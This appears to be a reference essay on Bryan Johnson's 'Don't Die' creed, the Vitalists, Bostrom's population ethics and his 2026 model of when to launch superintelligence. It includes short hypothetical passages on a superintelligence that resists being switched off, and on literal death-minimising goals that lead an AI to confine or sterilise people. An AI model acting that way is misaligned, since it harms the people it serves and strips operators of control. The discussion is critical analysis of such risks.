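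### Is staying alive what everyone wants?

In Weiss's *How Not to Die in 2025*, Johnson calls "don't die" the "most fundamental of all human desires". He counts religions, careers and children as versions of it, since each promises that something of a person will outlast death. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association who has known Johnson for years, thinks this conflates two ideas. Cannon (2025), in *Don't Die Can Be Good But Thriving Is Always Better*, points out that parents have died to save their children and soldiers to defend their countries. If "don't die" refers to bodily death, many people have cared more about other aims. If it includes living on through one's children or work, nearly everyone pursues it, but a person can achieve it and still die. Johnson needs the bodily meaning, since he would not be satisfied if an AI killed everyone but preserved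 their libraries.

Johnson also shifts between wanting to live now and wanting to live indefinitely. He told Solana that he had never sought eternal life, and that "don't die right now" is the only version people can understand. He told Weiss that living for tomorrow and living forever are "identical concepts". They are identical only if every tomorrow brings a new reason to want another. When the hosts of the Bankless podcast asked why he didn't want to die, Johnson said that he had some cool things happening on Thursday and Friday, and fun plans for the weekend. That answer makes his wish to live depend on having plans.

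Cannon's main objection is that survival is an instrumental goal, something people need in order to get whatever else they want. Surviving lets a person play, he writes, but "all of the points come from thriving". In the Weiss interview, Johnson answers this sort of objection by saying that the dead can't ask what life is for, so existing has to come first. He is right that existing comes first, but that doesn't make survival the purpose of life.

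Cannon's own proposal is not much easier to use. He defines thriving as achieving one's final goals, whatever they are, which makes it universal by definition. But he concedes that one person's thriving may come at another's expense, so engineers who wanted an AI to promote thriving would still have to decide whose goals it should serve.

Vinokour (2025) makes a harsher version of the complaint in *Vampire Weekend*, a report from a Don't Die summit in New York. She applies the philosopher Max Horkheimer's term "instrumental rationality", by which he meant looking for the most efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is worthwhile. One slide at the summit read "NEVER LET YOUR MIND DECIDE". Her criticism seems fair to the health programme but a little unfair to Johnson, who does give a reason for putting survival first, which is that nobody knows what is coming.

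### What follows from not knowing the future

If nobody can predict what life will be like after superintelligence, nobody can say that it will be worth living. Cannon observes that if existence could become better without limit, it could apparently become worse without limit too. His father died of cancer at 47, and Cannon thinks that death was better than prolonging the suffering. He also cites science fiction. In *Altered Carbon*, torturers revive their victims to kill them again. In *The Matrix*, machines keep human beings alive as a biological resource, so the species has survived and Johnson's highest value seems secure.

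Johnson comes close to accepting this kind of outcome. He asked the Bankless hosts to imagine an existence with "nowhere to go, nothing to do, no one to become". One host said it felt like jail. Johnson agreed that nothing could be more offensive to human consciousness and said that was why he liked the thought experiment. He asked whether the hosts were open-minded enough to try it for a month. A curious person might well agree to a month, but if a superintelligence imposed such a life, there might be no way to leave it.

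A better argument from ignorance is that death is irreversible, so anyone unsure of what to want should stay alive and decide later. Johnson may have this in mind when he says that people who are still alive have "the luxury of solving these other problems". But someone locked up for life can't act on a later decision, even though they are alive. The argument therefore supports keeping people able to choose, and being alive is only one condition for that. This leads back to existential risk in Bostrom's sense, which covers more than extinction.

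The Bankless hosts asked Johnson what would happen if Vladimir Putin never died, or if Warren Buffett's fortune compounded for thousands of years. Johnson called this one of the easier problems for a species to solve and suggested term limits and periodic taxes on wealth. One host replied that such coordination problems seemed to him the hardest of all. Johnson can at least say that societies have always found ways to overthrow ordinary dictators. But a dictator who controlled a superintelligence might be impossible to overthrow, and then surviving first and fixing the rest later would be bad advice.

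Johnson seems to believe that some of the future can be predicted. He expects AI to help defeat ageing, and cites how quickly DeepMind solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold. He also says that a superintelligence's only enemy would be entropy, the tendency of everything to run down. If he can reasonably predict that much, other people can reasonably predict that they will still dislike pain and want their friends around.

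### From one life to the species

When the Bankless hosts asked whether the individual's or humanity's existence was the highest virtue, Johnson said "a combination of both". Salvo's *Chasing Immortality* quotes him elsewhere as saying that his objective is "species maximization" rather than life maximisation.

Wanting to live does not commit anyone to wanting others, or the species, to survive. Two people in the water beside a lifeboat with one free seat are in conflict because both want to live. If people stopped having children, the last generation could still live long, happy lives, and the end of the species would not frustrate anyone's wish to go on living. The species has also survived so far even though every earlier generation died. One of the hosts kept the two aims separate. He wanted humanity to continue for thousands of years but felt there was something selfish about trying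 to continue himself.

Johnson replies that nobody can defeat death alone. He calls it a "team sport", in which each person's conduct affects everyone else's. This gives a selfish person a reason to cooperate with researchers, doctors and neighbours. It gives much less reason to care about people who will be born in 300 years, unless the selfish person expects to be alive then.

Superintelligence links personal survival to species survival more strongly. If it might kill everyone at once, a person who wants to live and a person who wants humanity to continue both have reason to prevent that. They may still disagree about how long to wait before building it.

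Some critics think personal survival and species survival conflict even without AI. Reality Studies' *"Don't Die"?* argues that a desire like Johnson's to live forever is part of the thinking that puts life on Earth at risk. Gasda, a playwright who has corresponded with Johnson, writes that a society that accepts mortality values passing something on above all else, whereas people who expect to escape death will make biological self-maintenance the point of life. That could happen, but people who expect to be alive in 2200 would also have a personal interest in the climate of 2200, which most current voters do not. There is no evidence yet on which effect would be stronger.

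### The Vitalists' shorter route

The Vitalists, who want governments to put defeating death above every other goal, reach a similar ranking without any premise about AI. According to *Meet the Vitalists*, Nathan Cheng tells audiences that if life is good and has inherent moral value, it logically follows that we should extend lifespan indefinitely. His co-founder Adam Gries thought about the purpose of life during part of the pandemic and decided that "life is the purpose of life". The Vitalists chose a new name partly because "transhumanism" covers ambitions well beyond defeating death.

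Their argument is simpler than Johnson's and has a different gap. If life is good, then more of it is worth having, other things being equal, but it doesn't follow that more life should outrank every other good. Education is also good, yet few people would spend the whole national budget on schools. Gries is more moderate than the creed when he talks about money, asking what 1% of GDP could do for longevity.

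None of the five statements in the Vitalist declaration mentions AI. A Vitalist who expects AI to cure ageing could read the declaration's call for freedom from ageing "as soon as possible" as a reason to speed up AI development, while one who expects AI to kill everyone could cite the statement that death is humanity's core problem as a reason to stop it. The founders' practical work has been political. They considered moving about 10,000 supporters to Rhode Island to influence elections there, and later advised Montana lawmakers on a law that lets clinics sell experimental treatments after preliminary safety tests.

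### An order to minimise deaths

Johnson's single goal would be most useful for AI if it were simple enough to give to a machine. Engineers who took him literally might instruct a superintelligence to minimize the total number of human deaths from now on.

About eight billion people are alive. If ageing remains incurable, all of them will die, and so will everyone born later. The surest way to limit total deaths is to prevent births, which caps the number at about eight billion. Even with a cure for ageing, if accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, people would live for 2,000 years on average and then die, so every birth would still add a death. Measured by total deaths, killing everyone tonight scores the same as sterilising them and letting them live out their natural lives, and both score better than letting people have children.

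The engineers might instead ask the machine to minimize each person's chance of dying in a given year. It could then confine everyone to padded rooms and impose a strict diet and bedtime. If they asked it to maximize the total number of years lived, it could breed as many people as possible and give them only what they need to stay alive.

Cheng's speech suggests another amendment. He asks his audience whether anyone thinks *involuntary* death is a good thing, so he objects to deaths that people have not chosen. An AI told to minimise involuntary deaths could still confine people. It could also lower the count by persuading dying people to consent, and engineers would have to specify how much persuasion makes a choice involuntary.

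They could forbid all these things one by one. They would tell the machine to let people move about freely, have children, climb mountains and refuse treatment, and how to weigh each of these against the risk of death. But they would then have written down a good part of human ethics, including the disputed questions that "don't die" was meant to avoid. Johnson would have particular trouble with the rule about freedom. He told the Bankless hosts that freedom is the moral philosophy of 2025, and that people in 2500 will look back on this period as the time when humans discovered that existence mattered more.

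### Teaching by example

Johnson could answer that he never proposed a literal instruction. He suggests that people practise "don't die" themselves, as examples to AI. He illustrates this with school lunches. Adults forbid children to smoke but serve them pizza and canned vegetables, and he thinks a species that valued existence would stop serving such food.

Johnson doesn't explain how eating better would affect a superintelligence. The most plausible mechanism is that today's language models learn from human writing, so changes in how people behave would eventually appear in their training data. But that writing also records several thousand years of war, and Johnson expects the decisive period to be over within decades at most. A machine could also learn that people want to live without having the goal of keeping them alive.

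A machine that imitated people who practise "don't die" could also learn the wrong lesson, because those people mostly look after their own lives. If it copied them, it would look after its own existence and would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, which is what I. J. Good feared in 1970. Johnson's language encourages the confusion, since he describes his philosophy as being for "all of intelligence" and thinks that any superintelligence would be trying not to die. Safety requires a machine that protects human lives and lets its operators switch it off, and people cannot teach it to do that through their own health habits alone.

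### A goal to coordinate around

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks Johnson has no plan. In *Technology Review jumps the shark*, he responds to a 2025 MIT Technology Review interview in which Johnson presented Don't Die as a new religion. Religion Watch's *On/File* describes its planned practices, including mantras, opening rituals and sessions where people apologise to their bodies for harming them. Marcus found no discussion of how any of this would defend anyone against superintelligent AI. He adds that a man who "gave himself over to algorithm" seems a poor choice to lead resistance to AI.

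This complaint is correct about method. Johnson's interviews contain no technique for giving a machine a goal or checking which goal it has. The New York summit's programme consisted of fitness tests, a lecture on habits, a critique of attendees' health routines and a dance party.

The best reply is that alignment also needs agreement among people, and a modest shared goal might help produce it. Rival governments that will never agree about religion or markets could agree that they would rather not die. Johnson cites the first month of Covid, when, as he remembers it, the whole world shut down "on a dime". He expects a comparable shock from AI, perhaps a "Chernobyl moment", after which people will divide into those who will risk death for power and wealth and those who won't. On this view, his job is to have "Don't Die" ready as a slogan before that shock comes.

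Covid is a mixed precedent. As Johnson says, people were soon fighting about shutdowns and vaccines, although hardly any of them wanted to die. They disagreed about how dangerous the virus was and which measures were justified. Their shared wish to live settled neither question, and it doesn't settle them for AI either. Johnson calls Yudkowsky a friend and admires his earnestness, but says it remains to be seen whether he is right. In Rude Vulture's *Longevity Guru Bryan Johnson Warns AI May Replace Humanity*, Johnson describes himself as neither a doomer nor a believer in utopia, and his advice is "let's not be stupid", which both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it quickly could endorse.

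Anyone who accepts "don't die" can't defend risking everyone's life for profit, market share or national prestige, which are real motives in the AI race. Treating the slogan as a ban on such risks also avoids most of the problems with telling a machine to minimise deaths, because the ban restricts the risks people may take and doesn't give a machine a number to reduce.

But if the purpose is coordination, the goal should require as little of people as possible, and Johnson has tied his to a diet, a bedtime and his own reputation. He told MIT Technology Review that his religion would be less centred on its founder than other religions are. On 29 July 2026, after announcing his illness, he wrote that he wondered whether he had "taken this whole longevity thing too far", and the post made headlines. Gasda thinks the illness may strengthen Johnson's following by casting him as a prophet attempting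 a miracle, but that would make the movement more dependent on him.

The more sceptical of the two Bankless hosts had warmed to the idea by the end of the interview. He said he changed his mind when he heard that it meant "don't die for us" and not only for himself. Plenty of people expect to die at about 85, don't much mind, and would still like humanity to outlive them. They could readily accept Johnson's other three rules, but the first, which made him famous, is the most likely to put them off.

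## Whose lives count: people alive now or all future generations

People who want to live indefinitely have more to lose from a delay in building superintelligence than people who only want humanity to outlive them. If engineers spend ten more years making it safe, many in the first group will die before it can help them, while the second group loses almost nothing because humanity gets the same future ten years later. Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known argument for each side, in two short works that appeared about a year apart.

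### The dragon and the price of a day

In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002), a dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat, always the old. As it grows, its demand rises to a hundred thousand a day. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and orators explain that being eaten is part of being human. Meanwhile, the king leads his army against a tiger that killed one farmer. Engineers eventually propose a missile to kill the dragon. The king's adviser on morality objects that killing it would undermine human dignity, and a small boy says he wants his granny back. The missile takes twelve years to build and kills the dragon, and the king then asks why they started so late.

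In Bostrom's fable, the dragon stands for ageing. He argues that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to kill the dragon, and that real people have compelling reasons to end ageing because their moral position is the same. His goal is more years of health, since he thinks extra years of frailty would be pointless. He estimates that, at about 70 deaths a minute, more people than live in Canada would die if a cure arrived in 25 years instead of 24.

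The fable appeared in the same volume of a transhumanist journal as Bostrom's paper on existential risks, and the *Journal of Medical Ethics* reprinted it as *The fable of the dragon tyrant* (2005). Life-extension groups adopted it. Methuselah Foundation's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* describes it as "a clear call to action", and Fight Aging!'s *The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant* estimates that each year of delay results in fifty million deaths, more than the 37 million implied by Bostrom's rate.

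The story also includes a case for delay. A week before the planned launch, the chief engineer tells the king that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years, which at the dragon's rate means some 146 million deaths. The king orders another week of checks. On these figures, he is right if the checks lower the chance of a miss by at least about half a percentage point. He can compare waiting with failing because he can measure both in his subjects' lives. But his engineers can build another missile if the first one misses, while nobody could try again after a superintelligence had killed everyone.

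Nobody in Bostrom's fable counts people who don't yet exist. Bostrom mentions that couples had more children, so the population never shrank, but he treats this as no consolation. The boy wants his own granny, and a new baby next door would not replace her. Bostrom's treatment is harder to explain on the total view, the simplest impersonal view. As Lewis (2018) describes it in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, creating someone who lives happily for 50 years is just as good as giving 50 more happy years to a person who already exists. If every elder who dies makes room for a baby with an equally good life, total wellbeing hardly changes. A believer in the total view can still oppose ageing because of the illness, grief and lost experience it brings, but has less reason to count each death as a pure loss.

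### The lives that delay prevents

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) again counted the lives lost to delay, but this time they were the lives of people who might never exist. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy people, so each year that humanity puts off settling space means fewer of those people will ever live.

To estimate it, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy and contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support about 10²⁵ simulated people, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each lives for about a century, then every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that people could live in computers,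 Bostrom also gave a biological version. With ten billion people around each star, delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives every second. Milan Ćirković had published a far higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but Bostrom thought it assumed too much about how efficiently a civilisation could use energy.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict, even though these numbers imply that bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by a few decades at most. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, and raising the chance of ever settling space by one percentage point gains at least as much. Since the future should last longer than a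 billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The number of people around each star cancels out of this comparison, so someone who finds 10³⁸ simulated people absurd can still accept the result. The argument depends much more on what happens after the danger passes. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it could expect about nine more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add only one, which is valuable but not astronomical. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the risk eventually falls to a very low level and stays there. One reason to believe it will is the expectation that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from later dangers, but people who think superintelligence is a fantasy would need another reason.

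According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the value lost through delay, but longtermist writers now usually use it for the value that would be lost through extinction. Most of these writers remember Bostrom's paper for its second half.

### If only existing people count

Bostrom also asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. Such a person could in principle care about everyone who will ever live, but in practice would focus on the people alive now. This is because almost any decision that changes the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who is born. Hardly any future person is therefore better or worse off because of the decision.

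Bostrom first supposed that no one alive in 2003 would live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Extinction would then shorten about six billion lives by an average of 40 years. He considered this loss roughly comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't override everything else.

Lewis made a more detailed calculation. In 2018 there were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would have meant losing 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% risk over the century and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would cut this risk by a hundredth. Each year of life saved then costs about $9,200 on average. The best health charities in poor countries can save a year of life for less, while extra health spending in rich countries costs more per year saved. One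 reader replied that if AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion of research cut that chance by a hundredth, each life saved would cost $125, compared with several thousand dollars for a charity that hands out mosquito nets. This figure is much lower mostly because the reader assumes ten times the risk and achieves the same proportional cut with a single payment of $1 billion, whereas Lewis assumes $1 billion every year for a century. Neither calculation counts future people. The reference entry *Ethics of existential risk* argues more generally that an existential catastrophe could be among the worst things imaginable even if future people don't matter morally, because it would cut short every life now in progress.

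Bostrom then dropped his first assumption. He argued that technology forecasts have a poor record, so nobody should assign less than about a 1% chance to some people now alive surviving until the age of space settlement. They might survive through a Singularity or a breakthrough in life extension, and then live for billions of subjective years. Avoiding extinction becomes more important to them because they have more to lose, but so does speed, because they have to survive until the technology arrives. Someone who counts only existing people must therefore "balance the risk of people dying of old age" against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom tries to work out that balance.

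Living people stand to gain an astronomical amount only if each additional year of life is worth about as much to them as the last. In a later talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) said that an ordinary person probably doesn't value living for a billion years a million times more than living for a hundred. If so, living people could still gain a great deal from superintelligence, but far less than the sums in the first half of *Astronomical Waste*.

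On the person-affecting view, being killed by an AI and dying of old age are the same kind of loss, because each takes from an existing person the years they would otherwise have had. An 80-year-old who dies loses a few years if ageing is never cured, but perhaps centuries if a cure was about to arrive. In the second case, a child killed by a misaligned AI also loses perhaps centuries. The comparison below uses the fable's rate of about 100,000 deaths a day and a usable future of a billion years.

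| | Counting only people alive now | Counting future generations too |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence kills everyone tomorrow | About 8 billion deaths | The same deaths, and every later life |
| Superintelligence, and with it a cure for ageing, comes 30 years later | About 1.1 billion deaths | The same deaths, and 30 years of a billion-year future |
| Cost of the delay as a share of the cost of extinction | About a seventh | About 3 in 100 million |

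The figures in the first column are close enough that a person could reasonably decide either way. In the second column, almost any reduction in risk justifies the wait. So two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research is progressing, and still disagree about a 30-year delay.

The philosopher Derek Parfit found the same gap by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. As *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* retells the argument, someone who counts only the present generation will see a much greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit counted all generations equally and thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because extinction also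 prevents all future generations.

### For and against counting only the living

The simplest argument for the person-affecting view is that nobody suffers by never being born. Its supporters say that morality is about making people happy and doesn't require creating more happy people, especially while so many existing people are suffering. They see this as a view about how to help others, and it gives a stranger on another continent the same weight as oneself. One critic of Bostrom's 2026 paper likened its stance to that of a sociopath who will kill anyone who gets in his way. The comparison seems unfair because the view counts every living stranger, whereas a sociopath is indifferent to them.

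Supporters also object that counting all future generations leaves people alive now with almost no influence on the decision. By Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, a billion-year future would contain about 10³⁰ lives, of which the eight billion people now alive would make up less than one part in a hundred billion billion. In comments on the 2026 paper, a defender of faster AI development called it ghastly to treat them as a rounding error, and said he would reject longtermism even if he thought the risks of AI were higher than he does. A longtermist can reply that each living person counts for as much as before and is merely outnumbered, but would still give a cancer patient waiting for a treatment the same answer as someone who didn't count her at all.

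The person-affecting view has trouble accounting for harm in the distant future. Suppose someone buries a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years. None of its victims exists yet, and burying it will probably change which people are born. Most people would still call it an attack on the victims. Lewis points out that some versions of the view avoid this problem by counting whoever exists when the bomb goes off. Under these versions, burying the bomb is wrong, but it is still no loss if the generations that would have followed its victims never exist.

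The view's judgements also change over time. For someone who counts only people alive today, preventing an extinction ten years from now is worth less than preventing one this year, because some of today's people will have died by then and their replacements don't count. Someone who applies the same view in ten years will count a different set of people. Lewis notes, in reply to a comment, that if every generation reasons this way, all of them may end up worse off than if each had taken some care of the next.

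Many people who hold person-affecting views count the misery of future people but not their happiness. Another of Lewis's readers remarked that someone fully committed to this might welcome extinction, because it would prevent all future suffering. Life-extension advocates who use the person-affecting view to argue for speed need a version that ignores both the misery and the happiness of future people.

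### What people seem to care about

Philosophers have not settled whose lives count, and much of the 2026 argument under Bostrom's paper was about which view ordinary people hold. His main critic argued that people care strongly, though not very consistently, about the future of humanity. Bostrom and the defender of faster AI thought people's behaviour suggested otherwise. Both sides cited evidence, but most of it was less relevant to extinction than they hoped.

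The defender first cited falling birth rates, reasoning that people who cared about posterity would have more children. Birth rates do show that few people are trying to fill the universe with descendants, which counts against the total view as a description of what people want. But they are little evidence of whether people care about extinction. A couple who stop at one child know that other couples will have more, and they may care a great deal about the world their grandchildren will live in.

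He also cited research on how heavily people discount the future in financial decisions. But people who don't save for retirement are neglecting themselves, and nobody concludes that they don't care about their own old age.

The critic pointed out that governments plan climate policy decades ahead, and the defender replied that emissions keep rising because voters prefer cheap fuel. Neither point distinguishes well between the two views, because many people alive today will still be alive in 2080, and someone who cares only about them has reason to want a stable climate.

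Nuclear waste is a clearer case, since governments expect to keep it contained for hundreds of years, and the people they are protecting do not yet exist. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on amenities for living citizens, and that by running up debt they may be taking more from future generations than they give. He is probably right that governments give future people little weight, but the waste rules show that they give them some. Neither side mentioned that these rules assume future people will exist and protect them from harm. A government could follow the rules without having a view on whether anyone should be alive in 2500.

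The critic's most relevant argument was a thought experiment in which everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until they die. He was confident that practically any elected politician would call this a catastrophe. That seems likely, and since nobody dies early, the person-affecting view has trouble explaining why it would be one. But his claim about politicians is a guess with no survey behind it. Infertility would also hurt living people, because many of them want children and the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it.

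Bostrom added that voters care relatively little about living foreigners, so politics in practice reflects concern for even fewer people than the person-affecting view covers. This is true, but it weakens the case for using people's behaviour to judge whose lives count. If voters' neglect showed that someone didn't count, it would exclude most of the eight billion people the person-affecting view is meant to protect.

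The evidence suggests that most people hold neither view. They put people they know first, and they also want humanity to continue, but they don't care ten times as much about a future with ten times as many people. Even a moderate desire for humanity to continue could matter in practice. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations, and thought its results were very sensitive to such changes.

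### A partial view and people's own wishes

Bostrom replied that he had never presented the person-affecting stance as the correct one, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. If ethics is complicated, he argued, philosophers may have to examine it one piece at a time. His earlier papers had worked out what follows from the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments decide, and he asked whether his critic would condemn those too. (The critic said he liked them.)

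The piece-by-piece method goes back at least to his 2014 talk, where he proposed a way to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain, and one does what they decide. The 2026 paper would then be a briefing for one party. This is a normal way to do philosophy, and the paper's abstract states its stance. But such a briefing can't show what the parliament should decide, especially when another party holds that one percentage point of risk outweighs ten million years of delay. The critic was also right that the paper's conclusions sometimes omit the condition that only existing people count, as when they call surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. A heart patient who dies on the operating table usually leaves a family and a society behind, and on an impersonal view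 the analogy should account for them.

Another objection applies even if only existing people count. Bostrom's models measure what is good for them in quality-adjusted years of life, but several readers protested that living people also want their children to flourish and the world not to end. If fulfilling such wishes is part of a person's good, then extinction harms living people beyond the years it takes from them, and humanity's future counts in the calculation because living people care about it.

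Bostrom had partly anticipated this. He wrote that an old man may accept a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren, and the young may accept an earlier one for the sake of their parents, so these concerns could roughly cancel out. In the discussion he agreed that people also want the world not to end, but thought this wish needed a separate analysis. The wish for humanity to continue favours a later launch, and no obvious concern offsets it, unless one thinks that humanity is likely to destroy itself by some other means while it waits.

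Counting people's wishes would not fully support the longtermist position, however. A grandmother may want her family line to continue for a few more generations without wanting 10³⁸ people to live around distant stars. One reader also observed that many people, religious and otherwise, find the prospect of superintelligence and biological immortality repellent, perhaps almost as much as the end of humanity. A calculation that included their wishes would have to count a successful launch of superintelligence, with ageing cured and nobody killed, as a loss for them.

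## How much AI risk a longer life would justify

In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom leaves out most of those wishes and asks when the world should launch superintelligence if the only aim is to give people now alive as many good years as possible. Version 1.0 was public by mid-February. Much of the argument about the paper concerns the 97% figure from its first and crudest model.

Bostrom starts from the claim that going without superintelligence is also dangerous. He says that 170,000 people die each day, but gives no source. That is about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would prevent most of these deaths.

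### Launch now or never

Suppose the world had to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life without it at 40 years, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

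If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years that people can already expect. By the same reasoning, a healthy 35-year-old should take a pill that has a 97% chance of killing them and a 3% chance of giving them 1,400 years.

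The result depends on how much life there is to gain. If superintelligence did not affect ageing and added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even probability would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 67%.

### When to launch

The world could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's second model finds the best time to stop waiting. It uses these quantities:

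- t is the number of years until launch, and t* is the value of t that gives people the most years of life.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch took place today.
- g is the share of the remaining catastrophe risk that safety research removes each year.
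- r is the same rate of progress in continuous form, r = −ln(1 − g).

After t years of research, the catastrophe probability has fallen to p₀e^(−rt). The average living person can then expect this many more years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest at

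t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then r is about 0.105, the bracket comes to about 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the catastrophe probability has fallen to about 18.6%, and about 21% of the people alive today have died of other causes. (The last two figures are this reference's arithmetic from Bostrom's formula, as are the other worked numbers below that do not come from his tables.)

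The formula is easier to understand if one solves for the risk at launch instead of the date. The best time to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which does not depend on today's risk. A world that starts at 80% risk should wait 13.8 years, but it launches at the same 18.6% risk as a world that starts at 50%. Redoing the calculation a year later gives a shorter wait, because a year of research lowers the risk while the launch threshold stays the same. One reader had worried that the launch would remain several years away each time the calculation was redone.

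The best wait depends on the speed of safety research in an unexpected way. Bostrom's table gives these waits for a starting risk of 50%:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

When research is very slow, waiting costs lives and buys hardly any safety, so the best policy on this measure is to gamble immediately. When it is very fast, the job is soon done. The longest waits come in between. (One entry in the paper's table seems to be a slip. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, where the formula gives 31.4.)

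Nobody has measured g, but in the model, raising it from 1% to 50% a year lowers the risk of extinction at launch from even odds to about one in thirty. The model also assumes that researchers know both the risk and how fast it is falling. A company that wrongly believed it was making fast progress would launch after four years, thinking the danger was almost gone.

The launch date depends much less on the 1,400-year figure than several readers supposed. They thought the figure arbitrary, and one said that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch the answer in almost every case. In the worked example, replacing 1,400 years with a million shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A much shorter gain does change the answer. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, they should wait over 19 years.

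The assumed death rate before launch is more doubtful. At a constant 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom chose 2.5% because it gives an average remaining life of 40 years, which is about right. But most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, and a constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years. Only deaths before the launch affect the best date, so the model makes a short delay look much deadlier than it would be. A rate of 1% roughly allows for today's population growing older during the wait. At that rate, even with no weight given to future generations, the formula gives a wait of about 17 years, nearly twice as long as before, and a launch at 8% risk.

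### If only humanity's survival counts

In 2021 Binder published a simpler model, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner. Binder leaves out individual deaths and asks how to give humanity the best chance of surviving. Waiting is still risky, because a war or an engineered plague might destroy humanity before a superintelligence exists to prevent it. Binder calls this background danger a "state risk", which lasts as long as humanity remains vulnerable, and calls the launch a one-off "transition risk".

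If humanity waits t years to launch, its chance of surviving is e^(−bt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)), where b is the yearly background risk of extinction, p₀ is the starting launch risk and r is the rate at which that risk falls. This chance is highest when the launch risk has fallen to b/(b + r). With an illustrative b of 0.1% a year, and the same starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, humanity should launch after about 38 years, when the risk reaches about 0.9%.

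The next table compares three launch dates on both measures. All the figures are this report's own calculations, and the life expectancies use Bostrom's 2.5% death rate.

| | Launch now | After 9.4 years | After 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability at launch | 50% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Share of today's people who die first of other causes | 0% | 21% | 61% |
| Expected remaining years for the average living person | 700 | 910 | 565 |
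| Chance that humanity survives | 50% | 81% | 95% |

Moving from the second launch date to the third lowers the average person's expected years of life by 345 and raises humanity's chance of survival by 14 percentage points. Both columns make the same assumptions about AI, but one model has people dying at 2.5% a year and the other has humanity facing a 0.1% annual risk of extinction. Launching immediately, with a 50% chance of killing everyone, still gives living people more expected years than the 38-year wait.

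Binder concluded that publishing safety research could sometimes make things worse, because a selfish government might launch an AI before the risk was low enough for humanity as a whole. A government that feared a nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, and by the same formula it should launch its AI once the risk fell to nearly 9%. If someone then published a technique that cut the risk from 15% to 5%, that government would launch straight away, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%.

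### Impatience, better lives and caution

Most people care less about a year of life in the 2900s than about next year. Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years at 3% annually, in addition to the chance of dying before they arrive. In the worked example, this raises the best wait only slightly, from 9.4 to 11.3 years, but it has a much larger effect on the launch-or-never choice. At 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years about 18, so the break-even probability falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year in the thirteenth century of a person's life as much as the coming year.

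Life after a successful launch might also be better, with youthful bodies and great wealth. If it were twice as good as life now, the best wait would drop to 6.7 years. However good it became, everyone in the example should still wait at least three and a half years, because until then further waiting would gain more from safety research than it would lose to death and impatience.

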